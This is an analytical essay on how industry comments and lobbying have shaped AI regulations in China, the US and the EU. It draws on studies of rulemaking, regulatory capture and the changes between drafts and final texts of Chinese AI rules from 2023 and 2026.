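Suppose a company tests its chatbot on the minimum samples. The chatbot gives 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000, which is enough, but it refuses only 279 of the 300 forbidden questions, below the required 285. After the company tightens its filter, the chatbot refuses 291 forbidden questions, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 legitimate ones, above the limit of 15. The legitimate questions include ones about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject.

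Officials also have good reason to ask their own questions because a model can pass the company's test without meeting the standard. A model that answers 89% of such questions acceptably on average is below the 90% standard, but it would still reach 900 acceptable answers in about one in six tests of 1,000 questions. If the company ran the test three times with fresh questions and reported the best result, its chance of a pass would be over 40%.

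These tests mostly concern banned content. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection than California's do.

The standard became less strict for companies during drafting. An early version required providers to keep a blacklist of data sources and not train on them, but the committee later dropped this requirement, according to *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

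### Who asked for the changes in 2023

The CAC has published neither the comments on its draft generative AI measures nor its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Foreign associations sometimes publish their own comments, as the US-China Business Council did with its *Comments on the Draft Provisions on Regulating and Facilitating Cross-Border Data Flow* (2023). Nothing similar seems to be public for the generative AI draft, so researchers have to work from public statements and the draft and final texts.

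The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a method of breaking a regulation into its terms and requirements and tracing each one back to the academics, bureaucrats and journalists who shaped it. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists "corporate thought leadership" among the influences on China's earlier rules. The method works better for provisions that were added than for those that were removed, since a deleted deadline leaves no wording in the final version to trace.

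The closest match between a proposal and the final measures came from academics. Seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring security assessments only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as Sun and Zeng reported in June 2023. The CAC adopted that limit. Others may have suggested it too, but this proposal was specific and was public before the final text appeared.

The evidence of company influence is broader and less exact. Sun and Zeng write that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry. They base this partly on public statements by industry representatives who doubted that anyone could guarantee the truth of training data. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had lobbied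 successfully while rules were in draft, but she did not link any company to a particular clause of the 2023 measures.

The April draft applied the phrase "core socialist values" to the content a model generates. The newspaper reports that the draft required training data to reflect those values, which makes the change look larger than it was.

Ministries concerned with growth probably also influenced the final measures. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version, including the ministries for industry and science and the state planning commission. The final text has new articles encouraging innovation, shared computing resources and public training data. According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the measures internally on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, and published them seven weeks later. Without an intermediate version, outsiders cannot tell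 whether the other ministries asked for changes before or after that approval.

The government also had its own reasons to soften the rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China loosened restrictions on technology from 2022 to early 2025 to boost its economy. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the July text an abrupt turn towards innovation after a draft focused on control. Even China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, warned during the consultation that the AI industry was likely to bear heavy costs. Some changes may simply have fixed a rushed draft, which Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls "a makeshift effort".

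All this is fairly good evidence that criticism from outside the CAC affected the measures. But any one company's influence is hard to identify, because the companies and the ministries promoting economic growth wanted much the same thing.

### The 2026 rule on human-like AI

A later rule on companion chatbots and other services that imitate a human personality offers a test of whether the CAC generally softens its drafts. The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, warned that the draft could add significant compliance burdens. The final rule, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese, followed on 10 April and took effect on 15 July.

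| Part | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for "emotional interaction" | Only "continuous" emotional interaction, so ordinary customer service and work assistants are out | Softened |
| Training data | Must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture | Must fit core socialist values | Softened slightly |
| Training on users' conversations | Needs separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Softened |
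| Security assessment | At launch, after major changes, or at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | The same, and whenever provincial or national officials call for one | Widened |
| On-site checks | Officials "shall" inspect and audit if they find it necessary | Officials "may" inspect; no audit | Inspection survived, audit dropped |
| Fines set by the rule | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if people come to harm | Widened |

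Companies again got relief from duties that would have changed how they build products. Han Kun had suggested in January that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition, and the final rule supplies one. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, had expected AI companies to object collectively to the proposed rule on users' conversations, in a critique translated by ChinAI. The existing technical standard let companies train on conversations by default if users could find the off switch within four clicks. The proposed requirement for separate consent would have meant asking each user directly, and many would have refused. The final rule still requires separate consent for some conversations, such as one about a user's illness, but not for ordinary ones about topics like football.

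Ding also predicted that the CAC would weaken the clause on socialist values in training data because it would be very hard to enforce. The CAC dropped the reference to traditional culture but kept the one to socialist values. This suggests that companies have more success changing commercial and technical duties than political ones, though one clause isn't enough to establish this.

The final rules kept the inspection power, as the 2023 measures did. The change from "shall" to "may" matters little, because the draft already let officials decide whether an inspection was necessary. Providers must still support inspections, and officials can now order an assessment of a service even if it meets none of the other triggers.

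The fines went the opposite way from 2023, when the CAC removed them. Fines of 100,000 and 200,000 yuan are trivial for a large company, but they are the most that a Chinese ministry's rule can normally impose without the State Council's approval. The higher fine applies only when a violation endangers life or health and does actual harm. The final rule also bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, whereas the draft would have allowed companion services with a guardian's consent.

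The influence of growth ministries can't fully explain how these drafts change. Latham & Watkins lists the planning commission and the industry ministry among the bodies that issued the final rule with the CAC, much as in 2023, but the police ministry and the market regulator signed it too. Any of them could have asked for the fines. According to Han Kun, extreme incidents involving human-like services had already added to the pressure for regulation. Such incidents give officials a much stronger reason to be strict than they had when the main complaint was inaccurate training data.

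## How far the changes can be put down to industry comments

China does not publish the comments on its drafts, but even reading them would not show which ones influenced the final rules. Political scientists have tried to measure the effect of comments on hundreds of rules, mostly on subjects other than AI. Their work suggests that business comments probably shape the details of some rules, but it seldom shows that one company's comment caused a particular change.

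### American rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. *Comments that Count* (2026) reports a similar pattern for corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The agency was more likely to cite letters from publicly traded companies and to make material changes in their favour.

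One possible reason is that few others write detailed comments. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 environmental rules on toxic air pollution. The regulated firms sent most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, while groups representing the people at risk sent only a few general comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

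Agencies also turn many requests down. *When Will They Listen?* reports that, on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, and that requests for clearer language succeeded more often than requests for a different policy. Even a citation to a comment in the final rule is weak evidence of influence. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks this is because agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect a rule in court.

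A commenter can also look influential because so much of a proposal changes anyway. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 proposed US rules with their final versions and found that only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. A lobbyist who asked for the removal of ten obligations picked at random would therefore see about seven disappear or change beyond recognition. Leahey's method counts a heavily reworded obligation as gone, even if it means the same thing. Only about 0.6% of surviving obligations switched between "must" and "may", so a company that asks for such a switch and gets it has better evidence of influence than one that asks for a deletion and gets it.

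### European Commission rules

The European Commission's procedure suits this research better because the Commission publishes a complete draft that its senior officials have already approved. The preliminary paper *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) compares the drafts and final texts of 482 Commission regulations from 2015 to 2023, along with 129,153 comments. The sample includes implementing regulations, the type of act the Commission used in 2026 for its rules on model evaluations.

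On average, the Commission changed 10.7% of the binding text after comments. Logeart could match 10.7% of those changes, or roughly 1% of the binding text, to words in a specific comment. This method misses requests that the Commission granted in its own words, and it may mistake a stock phrase for influence. When she used the language model GPT-4 to judge success instead, the share of organisations' comments counted as successful fell from 29% to 13%. By this measure, business associations succeeded 15% of the time, non-governmental organisations 14% and companies 12%, so business had little advantage.

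Meetings with senior Commission figures made more difference. Logeart compared similar comments from organisations that had and had not had such meetings. Those that had were found to have 22% to 29% higher odds of success, enough to raise a 13% chance to 15% or 16%. She then used the arrival of a new Commission in 2019 to look for the reason, and found suggestive evidence that current political connections mattered more than the information a group supplied.

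Other European research has reached different conclusions about both business and information. In *When and why does business lose*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall studied laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Outcomes tended to move towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what business wanted, because business was usually defending the existing rules against a Commission that wanted new ones. Both findings could be right, since companies can fail to stop a law and still win exceptions when officials write the details.

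Klüver analysed 2,696 interest groups in Commission consultations for *The Power of Information* and concluded that their success depended largely on how much information their whole coalition supplied. A single company's paper may therefore matter less than the number of allies who submit supporting material. But Klüver relied on automated text analysis, and Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) showed in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups* that the documents groups send to the Commission often don't fit the assumptions of such methods.

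### Research on AI policy

Studies of AI policy cover how companies exert influence more than how often they succeed. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed experts from government, research and civil society in early 2024. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Only one expert raised swamping officials with information, the tactic most closely tied to written comments.

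Companies may set the agenda for a rule before there is a draft to comment on. Some of the experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, would become the starting point for regulation. California's SB 53 later required large developers to have such policies, but comparing successive versions of the bill would not reveal any influence the voluntary policies had on it.

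*AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared comments from 755 organisations with the US AI Action Plan of 2025. The plan included popular requests such as AI education and more energy for data centres, but left out three others: privacy legislation, guidance on copyright and guardrails for high-risk uses. The administration also emphasised "woke AI", which few of the organisations had mentioned. This suggests that officials took up the requests that suited their existing plans.

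*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States and judged that none of the three governments was responsive to the public. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, without changing the draft's structure or content. Australia did explain how the comments had led it to set up a temporary expert group.

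### What a comparison of texts can hide

Suppose an AI regulator publishes a draft rule in May that requires developers to hand over a model's weights within five days of a request. A company called Hollin submits a comment asking the regulator to allow 20 days and to try API access first. The final rule in November contains both changes. Neither version covers models that developers use only internally. Someone who reads only these three documents will conclude that Hollin won two concessions and that internal models were never in dispute.

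Both conclusions could be wrong. The regulator may have realised in April that it had nowhere secure to keep weights, and decided to start with APIs. If Hollin's lobbyist heard about this, they had nothing to lose by asking for the change, and asking made them look effective. The same doubt applies to South Korea's grace period, because the ministry had planned one before the trade associations asked.

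The longer deadline may have come from Marrick, a competitor that submitted no comment but met the minister in July. In Logeart's data, only 14% of the organisations that met senior Commission figures also commented on the regulations she studied, though many of the others presumably met about something else. In the United States, companies can also lobby the White House office that reviews draft rules. According to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) found that more lobbying of that office was associated with larger changes to rules, and that the process tended to favour business.

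Officials may propose a stricter deadline than they want so that they have something to concede. If they want 20 days, propose five and then settle on 20, a reader comparing the two versions would record a softened power, although the regulator got the deadline it wanted. The EU's move from 14 to 21 days for replies in enforcement cases could be a concession of this kind.

An internal draft from February may have covered models in internal use, until officials removed them because they expected developers to fight. A reader of the published versions would find no change and infer that industry had no influence, even though this would have been its biggest success. Yackee (2012), in *Ex Parte*, calls this agenda blocking and argues that early lobbying often has an important effect on American rules.

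Comments look more influential than they were if regulators had already planned a change or had padded the draft with provisions they expected to drop. If regulators abandoned a power before publishing a draft, the comments' influence doesn't show at all. These errors don't cancel out, and readers can't correct for both by giving less weight to every match between a comment and a change.

### Who takes part, and with what resources

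Individuals outnumber companies in many consultations, but among organisations, businesses are usually the largest group. The table combines companies with business associations and counts consumer and environmental groups as non-profits. The Australian and American figures come from Aaronson and Moreno, and the Commission's figures come from Logeart.

| Consultation | Comments | Individuals | Business | Non-profits |
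|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 447 published | 161 | 136 | 65 |
| US, open model weights, 2024 | 326 | 241 | 39 | 17 |
| 482 Commission regulations, 2015–2023 | 129,153 | 119,593 | 5,415 | 1,379 |

A large number of comments brings little influence on its own. Citizens wrote 93% of the comments to the Commission, but only 0.06% of those shared any wording with a later change. More than 9,000 individuals commented on the US AI Action Plan, according to IAPP, and nearly all of them were worried about copyright, which the plan didn't mention.

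Participation in AI consultations can also be fairly balanced. The draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. For the EU's Code of Practice, more than 1,000 stakeholders asked to take part and nearly 400 organisations were accepted, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right by headcount, but the developers also had their own workshops.

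The gap in resources is wider. According to counts cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and 77% of senior Commission figures' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, which campaigns against corporate power. That figure covers all technology rules, so the amount spent on AI evaluations must be much smaller. No comparable figure seems to exist for the groups that want stronger testing powers.

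### Technical knowledge or capture

On a more favorable view, officials need industry comments because developers know how long it takes to set up secure access to a model, who controls the servers, and which records a test would disturb. Without this knowledge, an official may demand something impossible, as China's internet regulator did in its draft duty on the accuracy of training data. If a company points out such a mistake and the regulator fixes it, the rule improves even though the company benefits.

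The opposing view is that companies use their position to get rules that serve them at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a match between a request and a change does not prove capture, because the change must also leave the public worse off. Harm to the public is hard to agree on, since the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of those experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

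Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are more pessimistic. They searched 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of regulatory capture, most often the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The count indicates how common these arguments and tactics are in news coverage, but not how often they changed a rule. Some people who say that regulation slows innovation also sincerely believe it.

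The two views overlap, because the people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that in technology regulation generally, policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts who are "not disinterested". A company can give officials accurate facts and leave out the ones that would support a stricter rule. Such selective disclosure came up in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues.

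Tran and colleagues tested one version of the capture theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as much research. These findings count against that version of the theory. They also weaken the claim that company comments are a main source of evidence, but only slightly, because a company can describe how its own systems work without citing anything.

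### Evidence that could separate them

Published reasons for each change would help most, provided they name a fact outsiders can check. China's narrower duty on training data fits the information view even though the regulator never explained it, because anyone can verify that the original duty was impossible to meet. The removal of California's 2030 audit fits that view poorly, since the legislature's analysis attributed it to opposition and gave no technical reason. This looks more like bargaining, which amounts to capture only if the bill would have served the public better with the audit.

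The California working group published a summary of the feedback it received and explained how it had used the comments. But it did not attribute them to individuals, so readers can't check whether it treated companies and campaigners alike.

Meeting records would need to give the date, attendees and subject. If officials changed a clause soon after meeting one developer, but had ignored the same argument from a university months earlier, access would explain the change better than information. Logeart's data cover meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, so they would miss a conversation with the junior official who drafts the text.

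Refused requests are also informative, but companies can ask for more than they expect to get, just as officials can put more in a draft than they expect to keep. A fairer test compares requests from opposing sides that have similar support. For the EU's 2026 regulation, Uuk's request for public declarations of interest and BSA's request for oral hearings both followed existing EU practice. The Commission adopted neither, so it treated a safety group and an industry association the same way on these two requests. It published no reasons, so outsiders can't tell why.
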